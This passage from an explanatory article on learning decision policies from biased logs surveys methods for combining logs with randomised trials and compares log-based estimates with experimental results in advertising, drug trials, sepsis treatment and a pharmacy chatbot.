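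If the log records only refunds and retention, this gives −14 + 24 = +10, which is the trial's estimate. The log becomes useful when it shows how the effect varies between customers. Suppose refunds seem to lower retention by 24 points among new customers and by 4 among long-standing ones, and the hidden bias is −24 points for both. The corrected effects are 0 and +20, so the company should give refunds only to long-standing customers. With equal numbers of each, the 20-point difference is more than three standard errors in the log but only 1.5 in the trial. *Combining Observational and Randomized Data for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2022) gives this shortage of trial data as one reason researchers have mostly used trials to estimate average effects.

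The method assumes that the bias has a simple shape. This assumption is weaker than unconfoundedness, which requires zero bias everywhere, but it can still fail. If the trial included only new customers and the bias among long-standing ones were really −4 points, refunds to long-standing customers would have no effect and would waste the company's money.

Kallus and colleagues tested the correction on 4,218 pupils from a Tennessee experiment that randomly assigned children to small or regular classes. They kept some of the rural and inner-city pupils as a trial and made a confounded log from the rest by deleting the higher-scoring half of the small-class pupils. The corrected model predicted the effects of small classes for different pupils better than models trained on either source alone. However, deleting high scorers may produce a fairly even bias, which would be easier for a simple correction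 to remove.

A trial can help estimate effects on outcomes it did not measure. *Using Experiments to Correct for Selection in Observational Studies* (2020) combines the Tennessee experiment with New York school records. For an outcome found in both sources, the estimated effect was positive in the experiment and negative in the records. Correcting for that gap changed the estimated effect on a second outcome, found only in the records, from −0.074 to +0.061. The correction requires an assumption about how the biases in the two outcomes are related. *What Should an Experiment Measure?* (2026) addresses the similar problem of estimating long-term effects, using Job Corps data with selection added artificially.

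More elaborate corrections do not always make an estimate more precise. Karim (2026), in *When Does Trial-Real-World Data Fusion Improve Precision?*, studied a method that uses a flexible model to learn the bias in outside records. In simulations, adding these records slightly reduced the variance when they were unbiased and nearly tripled it when the bias was largest. Karim also tried six combinations of real data, based on an HIV trial, a public-health trial and a job-training trial. Only one combination improved precision, and only marginally.

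### Randomness that nobody planned

Some logs already contain random variation that can serve as an instrument, like the two clerks who received calls at random. The more generous clerk gave 20 more refunds per 100 customers and kept two more of them, which implied an effect of 10 points per refund. That calculation depends on four assumptions:

- **The instrument changes the action.** The weaker its influence, the noisier the estimate. With 1,000 calls, the two-point difference in retention has a standard error of 3 points, and dividing by 0.2 turns that into 15. The company would need about 5,000 calls to match the precision of its 200-customer trial.
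- **Chance decides who gets which clerk.** This fails if the company sends difficult callers to its more experienced clerk. Placebo tests on the callers' earlier records can reveal some such failures.
- **The clerk affects retention only through refunds.** If the generous clerk's friendly manner keeps just one more customer in 100, the estimate rises by 1/0.2, or 5 points.
- **The generous clerk would refund everyone whom the strict clerk would.** The estimate then applies to the 20% of customers on whom the clerks disagree. Refunds may work differently for the others.

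An instrument can remove hidden confounding from a single decision, but it is less useful for whole conversations. Two clerks probably differ in many of their replies, and the analyst can't tell from their overall results which replies caused the difference.

### Users who choose their own language model

When a company offers several language models, its log records which one each user chose and how they rated the result. In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) study how to compare the models when users' preferences influence both the choice and the rating.

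Suppose half the users rate short summaries 90 and long ones 60, while the other half rate short ones 40 and long ones 80. Model A always writes short summaries, and model B writes long ones 80% of the time. If users choose the model that suits them, the average rating in the log is 90 for A and 72 for B. But the average would be 65 if everyone used A and 69 if everyone used B.

Jin and Syrgkanis combine three sources of data. A simulator reruns each model on stored requests, which shows what the model would write but not how users would rate it. A small experiment assigns models at random and collects ratings from a typical mix of users, here 65 for short summaries and 70 for long ones. The log has many more ratings, but they come from users who chose their model.

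They prove that the simulator and the experiment are enough:

value of model a for request x = average of r(x, m) over the outputs m that the simulator draws from model a,

where r(x, m) is the average rating of output m in the experiment. For model B, this is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 65 = 69. The proof relies on the fact that a model's output depends on the request and not on who sent it. Random assignment therefore gives every output a typical mix of raters. The log isn't needed to identify the answer, but it may reduce chance error.

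In a longer conversation, users' hidden preferences influence their replies, which then influence the model's later outputs. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an agent that handles a whole complaint. It also applies only to models included in the experiment.

Jin and Syrgkanis tested several methods on summaries that 20 systems wrote of 48 news articles. A language model scored the summaries. They simulated the users' choices, so neither the log nor the experiment came from real use. Each method had to pick the best system for articles it hadn't seen. The table shows how far its picks fell short of the best choice, on a scale from 0 to 1. The column headings give the number of logged ratings, then the number of randomised ones.

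| Method | 2,000 + 20 | 2,000 + 200 | 20,000 + 20 | 20,000 + 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0123 | 0.0123 |
| Randomised ratings only | 0.0170 | 0.0121 | 0.0140 | 0.0118 |
| Both, weighted as by Yang and colleagues | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0120 | 0.0120 |
| Log with a correction like that of Kallus and colleagues | 0.0200 | 0.0133 | 0.0133 | 0.0135 |
| Log used only to learn a compact description of outputs | 0.0330 | 0.0184 | 0.0365 | 0.0124 |

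Two hundred randomised ratings did about as well as 20,000 logged ones. The second method ignores the log, so its two scores with 20 ratings, 0.0170 and 0.0140, can differ only by chance. That gap is larger than many of the gaps between methods, so the smaller differences mean little. Using the log alone also came close to the best score, which suggests that the simulated confounding did little harm here.

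The methods ranked differently when the goal was to estimate each system's average score. With 20,000 logged ratings and 100 randomised ones, the typical error was 0.109 using the randomised ratings alone, 0.048 using the log alone, and 0.023 using the method that learned a compact description. That method was the most accurate at estimating averages but usually the worst at choosing a system for a particular article.

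In another test, Jin and Syrgkanis invented the ratings so that they would know the true values. With 20,000 logged ratings and 20 randomised ones, the weighted combination did best at all six levels of confounding. With 100 randomised ratings, using those alone did best at five of the six, though by small margins.

### Letting the agent act while people correct it

Randomised data help an agent learn what its actions cause. For an agent that only imitates people, the standard remedy for compounding errors is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

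1. Train the agent to imitate the people in the log.
2. Let it act, perhaps with a person taking some of the turns.
3. Ask a person what they would have done in each situation it reached.
4. Add these answers to the training data, retrain the agent, and repeat.

If DAgger brings an agent's error rate down to 1% in the situations it reaches, the agent will get about 1 step in 100 wrong, compared with 37 in 100 for the earlier agent that never recovered from a mistake. DAgger also helps with the brake-light problem. An agent that relies on the light will approach a pedestrian with the light off, and the human expert labelling the situation will say to brake. With enough such labels, the light no longer reliably predicts the right action.

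DAgger doesn't give the agent information that only the person has. If the staff can hear a customer's anger and the agent can't, the agent will still learn from their answers to refund half of all customers at random. The answers don't show whether refunds work either. Counterfactual teaching, which Ortega and colleagues proposed, also trains the agent to predict the results of its own actions.

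Developers now use versions of DAgger to train language-model agents, usually with a stronger model in place of the person. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) found that the situations an agent meets differ more and more from the expert's as a task goes on. It therefore has the agent begin a task and the expert finish it, so the training data show how to continue from the agent's mistakes. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) mixes turns by the agent and its teacher, and reports consistent gains on unseen software tasks for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. *LLM4Cov* (2026), which trains agents to write test programs, collects its data in stages so that the data reflect the agent's behaviour as it changes.

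Labelling thousands of steps is practical for a teacher model but not for people. Labelling every step of 50 runs with 100 steps each would take 5,000 answers, many of them about situations the agent already handles well. People would spend less time if they took over only after the agent made a mistake, but someone would have to notice the mistake.

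## Policies learned from logs and then tested by acting

LaLonde could compare ordinary records with only one experiment. Advertising platforms and drug researchers have since made the same comparison hundreds of times, and a few developers have deployed policies learned from logs.

### Hundreds of advertising experiments

Facebook lets advertisers measure a campaign's effect by experiment. The platform randomly divides the target audience into a test group that may see the ad and a control group that never does. When the ad wins an auction to be shown to someone in the control group, the platform shows the runner-up instead.

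Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, used 663 of these experiments, with a median of about 7 million users each. To imitate an advertiser who had not run an experiment, they set the control group aside and compared test users who saw the ad with test users who did not. The control group then supplied the benchmark:

effect on users who saw the ad = (test group's rate − control group's rate) / share of the test group that saw it.

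They reported results as *lift*, the percentage by which the ad raised the rate among those who saw it. Suppose 77% of the test group saw an ad, the median in these experiments, and 1.077% of the test group bought something, compared with 1% of the control group. The effect on those who saw the ad is 0.077/0.77 = 0.1 percentage points. If 1.2% of them bought something, 1.1% would have done so anyway, and the lift is 9%. These figures imply that 0.67% of the test-group users who missed the ad bought something, so comparing them with the users who saw it gives a lift of about 80%. That comparison overstates the effect because people who are online a lot see more ads and also buy more.

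Gordon and colleagues tried to remove this bias with over 5,000 recorded features, including users' interests, their earlier purchases and Facebook's prediction of how each user would respond. They used neural networks in two methods, one that grouped users by propensity score, as Dehejia and Wahba had done, and a doubly robust estimator. The table gives the median lift for three kinds of outcome.

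| Outcome | Experiment | Doubly robust | Grouped by propensity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The doubly robust estimate differed significantly from the experimental result for about three-quarters of the 1,673 outcomes. Depending on the kind of outcome, it removed at least 80% of the raw comparison's error in 20% to 42% of cases and increased the error in 16% to 21%. Without an experiment, an advertiser would not know whether the estimate had reduced or increased the error for a particular campaign.

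The errors were large even though both groups, unlike LaLonde's, used the same platform in the same weeks and the platform recorded their outcomes in the same way. Poor overlap does not obviously explain the errors either. Gordon and colleagues point out that chance affects who sees an ad, for example through how far a user scrolls or whether the advertiser has already spent that day's budget. However, both methods did worse when few test users had missed the ad.

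Gordon and colleagues mainly blame missing data. A program chose the ads, so in principle Facebook could have recorded everything that went into each choice, which would have made the log as good as a trial. But the program updated its predictions continually, while the researchers had most user features only as they stood on the Sunday before the campaign. Facebook also did not keep the details of each auction, because storing billions of them a day would be very expensive.

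The experiments had finished before the analysis began. But Gordon and colleagues used one set of neural network settings for every outcome, so they could not have tuned each estimate towards its own benchmark.

### Repeating drug trials with insurance records

Medical researchers have had more success, at least with carefully chosen questions. Wang and Schneeweiss (2023), in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, describe an attempt to reproduce 32 drug trials from American insurance claims. For each trial, the team:

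1. wrote down whom the trial had admitted, which treatments it compared and what outcome it measured
2. found the nearest equivalents in the claims data
3. checked that there were enough patients, and that matching on propensity scores balanced the important confounders, without yet looking at how patients on each drug had fared
4. registered a full protocol in public
5. ran the analysis and compared the result with the trial's.

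Most results are *hazard ratios*. A ratio of 0.87 means that the outcome, such as a heart attack, occurred at a 13% lower rate with the drug than with the alternative. These are some of the results:

| Trial | Condition | Trial result | Claims, unadjusted | Claims, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER | Diabetes | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| HORIZON-PFT | Osteoporosis | 0.59 | 1.08 | 0.72 |
| ONTARGET | High blood pressure | 1.01 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
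| PARADIGM-HF | Heart failure | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.02 |
| IMPACT | Chronic lung disease | 0.85 | 1.22 | 1.13 |
| CAROLINA | Diabetes | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| PRONOUNCE | Prostate cancer | 1.28 | 1.70 | 1.35 |

Across all the trials, the correlation between the estimates from claims and the trial results was 0.82. Two-thirds of the estimates fell within the trial's 95% interval. The team could pool its databases for 30 of the trials. Adjustment moved the estimate closer to the trial's result in 21 of these and further away in eight.

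The errors could still change a decision. In the claims data, the treatment in IMPACT appeared to raise the rate of the outcome by 13%, but in the trial it lowered the rate by 15%.

The team knew the results of 30 trials in advance. Registering the protocols prevented it from changing an analysis after seeing the estimate, but the known results could still have influenced the protocols. The other two trials, CAROLINA and PRONOUNCE, were still running, so the team had to predict their results. Each estimate fell within its trial's interval. This is weak evidence of accuracy for PRONOUNCE, whose interval ran from 0.59 to 2.79, but stronger evidence for CAROLINA, whose interval ran only from 0.84 to 1.14.

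The team also chose trials that seemed reproducible with claims data, and dropped any for which it could not balance the confounders. Even among these, agreement depended on how closely the trial's design could be matched in the records. The correlation was 0.93 for the 16 closest matches and 0.53 for the other 16. Wang and Schneeweiss divided the trials this way after seeing the results, so the gap may be exaggerated. *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials* reports a later exploratory analysis of 29 of the trials. Three features accounted for much of the disagreement: treatment that began in hospital, which isn't recorded in claims; patients having to stop an earlier drug when they joined the trial; and drugs that take a long time to work.

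Confounding doesn't explain all of these cases. If a trial requires patients to stop taking their old drug and ordinary doctors don't, the trial and the records measure the effects of different treatments, and both results may be right.

A broader review, *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), found weaker agreement across 106 such comparisons from 49 studies. The correlation was 0.58 overall and 0.83 for the 62 closest matches. The estimates from records were on average about 3% lower than the trials', so errors in opposite directions largely cancelled out, as they had for different types of trainee. Only 17 of the 49 studies had publicly registered a protocol.

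### Treatment policies for sepsis

All these analyses estimate the effect of one choice, but a policy for intensive care has to choose again every few hours. The best-known example is the AI Clinician, which researchers at Imperial College London announced in 2018. It recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors often disagree about how much of each to give.

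According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, the developers trained the system on the records of 17,083 patients in Boston. They divided each stay into four-hour blocks and assigned the patient to one of 750 states for each block. For each state, the system learned a dose of fluid and a dose of noradrenaline, the most common vasopressor.

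Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* reported that the system's decisions matched or beat the doctors' 98% of the time. This figure came from past records, so it relies on off-policy evaluation and on unconfoundedness within each state, meaning that no other difference between patients in the same state affected both their treatment and their outcome. But a doctor at the bedside can see differences between two patients whom the system puts in the same state.

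The other main evidence was that patients survived more often when their doctors happened to give the doses the system would have chosen. This pattern can appear even when the doses don't affect survival, but *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care* took it as a sign that such systems could far exceed a clinician's lifetime of experience.

Suppose 800 patients are typical and 200 are getting worse in ways that the records don't show. Of the typical patients, 15% die whatever the dose, and of the others, 50% do. Doctors give the recommended dose to 90% of the typical patients but only 40% of those getting worse, because they try something else when the usual treatment is failing:

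| Dose | Typical patients | Patients getting worse | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recommended | 720 | 80 | 148 | 18.5% |
| Different | 80 | 120 | 72 | 36% |

Agreement with the system goes with half the death rate, although following its advice would save nobody.

A registry entry for a later study, *AI Clinician XP2*, describes running the system in real time in intensive care. The study was observational and planned for only 64 patients, so it could not have measured an effect on survival. The entry lists the study's status as unknown and was last updated in February 2023, on the day the study was due to start.

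### When to start vasopressin

Records and a randomised trial can be compared more directly on the narrower question of when to start vasopressin, a second vasopressor that doctors add when noradrenaline alone is not enough. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to choose the timing in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*. According to a 2025 summary of the same title by ESICM, a European intensive-care society, they trained the policy on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals, then checked it on 628 others from the same hospitals and 10,217 from elsewhere in the United States.

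The policy differed greatly from what doctors did. Lesnick, in a summary for other doctors, reports that it recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. It also recommended starting vasopressin when patients were on a lower dose of noradrenaline, a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. When treatment agreed with the policy, the adjusted odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower.

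The policy is hard to evaluate from the logs because its decisions overlap too little with the doctors'. If the policy would give the drug to 87% of patients and doctors gave it to 31%, they can agree on at most 44% of patients, made up of the 31% who got the drug and the 13% the policy would leave untreated. The evidence for the policy comes from this minority, which doctors did not choose at random.

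CHEST Physician, the magazine of an American chest physicians' society, treated the association as an effect in its headline *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*. In the same article, the critical-care specialist Natalie Achamallah cautioned that the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

A small hospital study shows how easily agreement with a rule can be associated with survival. In *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock*, de Nadal (2026) followed 155 patients at a hospital whose rule was to start vasopressin once noradrenaline reached 0.25, and not before. Of the patients whose doctors kept to the rule, 31% died, compared with 53% of the others. But the reported figures imply that 63 of the 98 patients treated according to the rule never reached 0.25 and never got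 vasopressin, so they counted as following it mostly because they weren't very ill. The gap remained after adjustment for recorded measures of severity, but de Nadal warns against reading it as an effect of keeping to the rule.

The randomised evidence comes from the *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*, which Intermountain Health, an American hospital group, ran with 2,050 patients. According to the University of Aberdeen's description, hospitals switched, in random order, between recommending that vasopressin be started when the dose of other vasopressors reached 0.1 and when it reached 0.4. The result appeared in October 2026. Giving the drug earlier does not improve survival, according to the headline of Europa Press' *administrar antes un medicamento para el choque séptico no mejora la supervivencia* (2026).

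This counts against reading the 19% as the effect of starting early, but the trial did not test the learned policy. It used one threshold for everyone, while the policy considered other facts about each patient. Doctors in the trial could also ignore the recommendation, which would shrink any difference.

The trial could also have missed a real benefit. If 30% of patients died under the later threshold, 19% lower odds of death would mean about 26% died under the earlier one. Even a trial of 2,050 patients that randomised each one separately would detect that gap only a little over half the time.

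An earlier sepsis policy, which researchers trained with limits on hidden confounding, relied more on vasopressors and less on fluids. MRINZ's *Landmark Australasian study finds no survival benefit from earlier vasopressors*, an announcement by a New Zealand research institute, describes another trial, which tested this general approach. Survival at 90 days was about the same whether patients got vasopressors early or fluids first, but early vasopressors led to fewer cases of fluid on the lungs (0.6% compared with 5%). Again, the trial tested a simple rule, not the learned policy.

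None of these studies randomly assigned patients to a treatment policy learned from a log. A 2026 review by Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, found ten randomised trials of AI or other decision software, with about 100,000 patients in all. In eight trials the software improved some part of care, such as how early staff noticed that a patient was getting worse, but it reduced deaths in only two. Those two tested systems that predict which patients are in danger rather than choose their treatment. Another 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, describes most of the evidence on AI-guided fluids as retrospective.

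### A pharmacy assistant trained on conversations

Chatbot developers can test a policy on live users much more easily. In *Grounded in Reality*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on logged conversations between pharmacists and patients, then deployed it in an online service that recommends over-the-counter medicines. The model has to decide what to ask next and when it has enough information to stop.

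Their method, Learn-to-Ask, uses the rest of each conversation to judge each turn:

1. Cut a logged conversation at some point.
2. Have a second language model list the useful facts that the pharmacist went on to find out.
3. Let the model in training propose a question, or propose to stop.
4. Give it credit for stopping only if the list is empty, and for continuing only if it is not.
5. If it was right to continue, add more credit for a question that targets something on the list.

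On 400 conversations set aside for testing, the share of a 7-billion-parameter model's questions that precisely targeted a listed fact rose from 13% to 41%, and the share of conversations it stopped at the right point rose from 16% to 93%. With behaviour cloning, the figures were 8% and 74%. Cloning did worse partly because it penalises a model for asking questions in a different order from the log, even though two good pharmacists may order the same questions differently.

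These scores measure agreement with pharmacists. In the four-week live test, some users talked to a larger model trained in the same way and others to the service's previous model. The new model gathered complete information in 93% of conversations, and 88% of its questions were good. Wei and colleagues treat these as the live counterparts of the scores from the log. The score for questions is much higher than it was on the log, but the live model had also learned from more than 100 times as much data, so the comparison doesn't show what changed when the model's own questions shaped the conversation. The main text also doesn't give matching figures for the previous model, so a reader can't tell how much the new one improved the service.

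Conversations with the agent led to a purchase 1.87 times as often as those in a parallel service staffed by people. That comparison used historical data, not random assignment, so the two services may have had different customers. Purchases are also a poor measure of whether people got the right medicine.

The task avoids some of the refund desk's difficulties. The pharmacists and the model read the same messages, so the pharmacists had few reasons for their questions that were hidden from the model. They also typically finished in three to five turns. Training never required the model to predict what would happen to a patient who took a different medicine. Wei and colleagues note that the model inherits the pharmacists' habits, including their brevity, and they leave predicting the results of new actions to future work.

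Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian (2026), in *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making*, propose training language models on records of decisions for uses such as healthcare. They tested the models only on artificial problems, and the training examples came from a program that could already choose the best or nearly best action.

### Driving and using software

A driving policy's agreement with human records can be a poor guide to what happens when it steers. In the driving-game experiment that de Haan and colleagues cite, the agent that was better at predicting human actions drove worse. In the tests used for *LEAD*, a network without cameras looked far more competitive when the tests didn't check recovery from small deviations.

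None of these comparisons took place on a public road. A simulator can show that a policy fails to recover from its own mistakes, but the other drivers it simulates may not react as people would.

Agents that use software are easier to test because a developer can reset a computer to the same state and run the agent again. Gonuguntla did this to check predictions from a log. Developers who train agents on tutorial videos can also run them on real tasks and count how many tasks the agents finish.

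A high score in a test where the agent acts shows that it can do the tested tasks. Unless the developer first used the log to predict the results, the test does not measure what can be learned from the log about the effects of actions.

### Comparing the cases

The cases differ on four points that earlier tests suggest are important:

| Case | Were people's reasons recorded? | Was there overlap? | Decisions | Was the analysis fixed in advance? |
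|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job training | Partly | Poor | One | No |
| Facebook ads | Too few details of each auction | Yes, but few users missed the ad | Treated as one | Same settings for every outcome |
| Drug trials from claims | Mostly, in the trials chosen | Yes, after matching | One | Yes, but most trial results were known |
| When to start vasopressin | Partly | Poor | Repeated until the drug starts | Policy checked on other hospitals |
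| Pharmacy assistant | Mostly | Not reported | Three to five questions | Live test came after training |

The drug trials did best, and they have the most favourable answers in the table. Facebook's data covered far more people and recorded more features than LaLonde's, with one decision and reasonable overlap, but still gave poor estimates. This suggests that the main problem is the lack of recorded reasons for the decisions.

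Five cases can't settle the matter, because they differ in many other ways. For instance, an ad changes behaviour very little, so even a small bias is large compared with its effect. The drug researchers also chose their questions, while Gordon and colleagues selected large experiments at random.

None of the cases in the table has both a long sequence of decisions and a randomised test of the whole policy, although many agents will have to make such sequences. The AI Clinician involves a long sequence of decisions, but its whole policy has not had a randomised test.

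### Making a biased log out of a trial

Researchers can start with a randomised trial and delete some of its cases to imitate a biased log, which lets them vary one factor at a time. They know the right answer from the full trial, and the outcomes are real instead of simulated.

Let p(a) be the probability of action a in the trial and b(a | x) the behaviour policy to imitate. The researcher keeps each case with probability

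b(a | x) / [M × p(a)],

where M is the largest value of b(a | x)/p(a), so that no probability exceeds 1.

Suppose a company decided refunds for 1,600 customers by coin toss, which gave 400 customers in each combination of mood and action. To imitate staff who refund 80% of angry customers and 20% of calm ones, the researcher sets M to 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and keeps every refunded angry customer, every refused calm one, and a random quarter of the rest. This leaves 400 refunded and 100 refused angry customers, and 100 refunded and 400 refused calm ones, as in the original refund log. The researcher can then hide the mood column and see which methods detect that something is wrong, or leave it in and see which recover the 10 points.

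The rule keeps the same share of angry and calm customers, 1/M of each, so the average effect stays the same. A poorly chosen rule can change it. Suppose half the customers are angry and refunds help only them, by 20 points, so the average effect is 10 points. If the researcher deleted three-quarters of the angry customers who were refused refunds, and nobody else, angry customers would fall from 50% to 38% of the data and the true average effect would fall to 7.7 points. A method that correctly estimated 7.7 for the remaining customers would then seem wrong when compared with the original 10.

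Kallus and colleagues confounded their log of Tennessee pupils by deleting pupils with high scores. This guarantees bias, but it selects directly on the outcome, which is not how teachers or refund staff make decisions.

A randomized trial can also test a policy before anyone uses it. The researcher sets aside some of the trial's customers, makes a biased log from the rest, and trains a policy on that log. The researcher then takes the customers who were set aside and averages retention over those whose coin flip assigned the action the policy would have chosen. This average is an unbiased estimate of the retention the policy would achieve. With 400 customers set aside, about 200 will match, which gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

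Both techniques become harder with more decisions. To imitate the same staff over 20 decisions, the researcher could keep only about one conversation in 12,000 (1.6²⁰). If the staff chose one reply only 55% of the time, the researcher could keep 15% of the conversations. Scoring a policy that always makes one particular choice is harder still because, as with reweighting, almost no conversation matches the policy throughout.

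The researcher also designs the bias in such a log, using a feature that the trial recorded. A method that works when the mood column is hidden from it may still fail when staff respond to something nobody measured, such as tone of voice.
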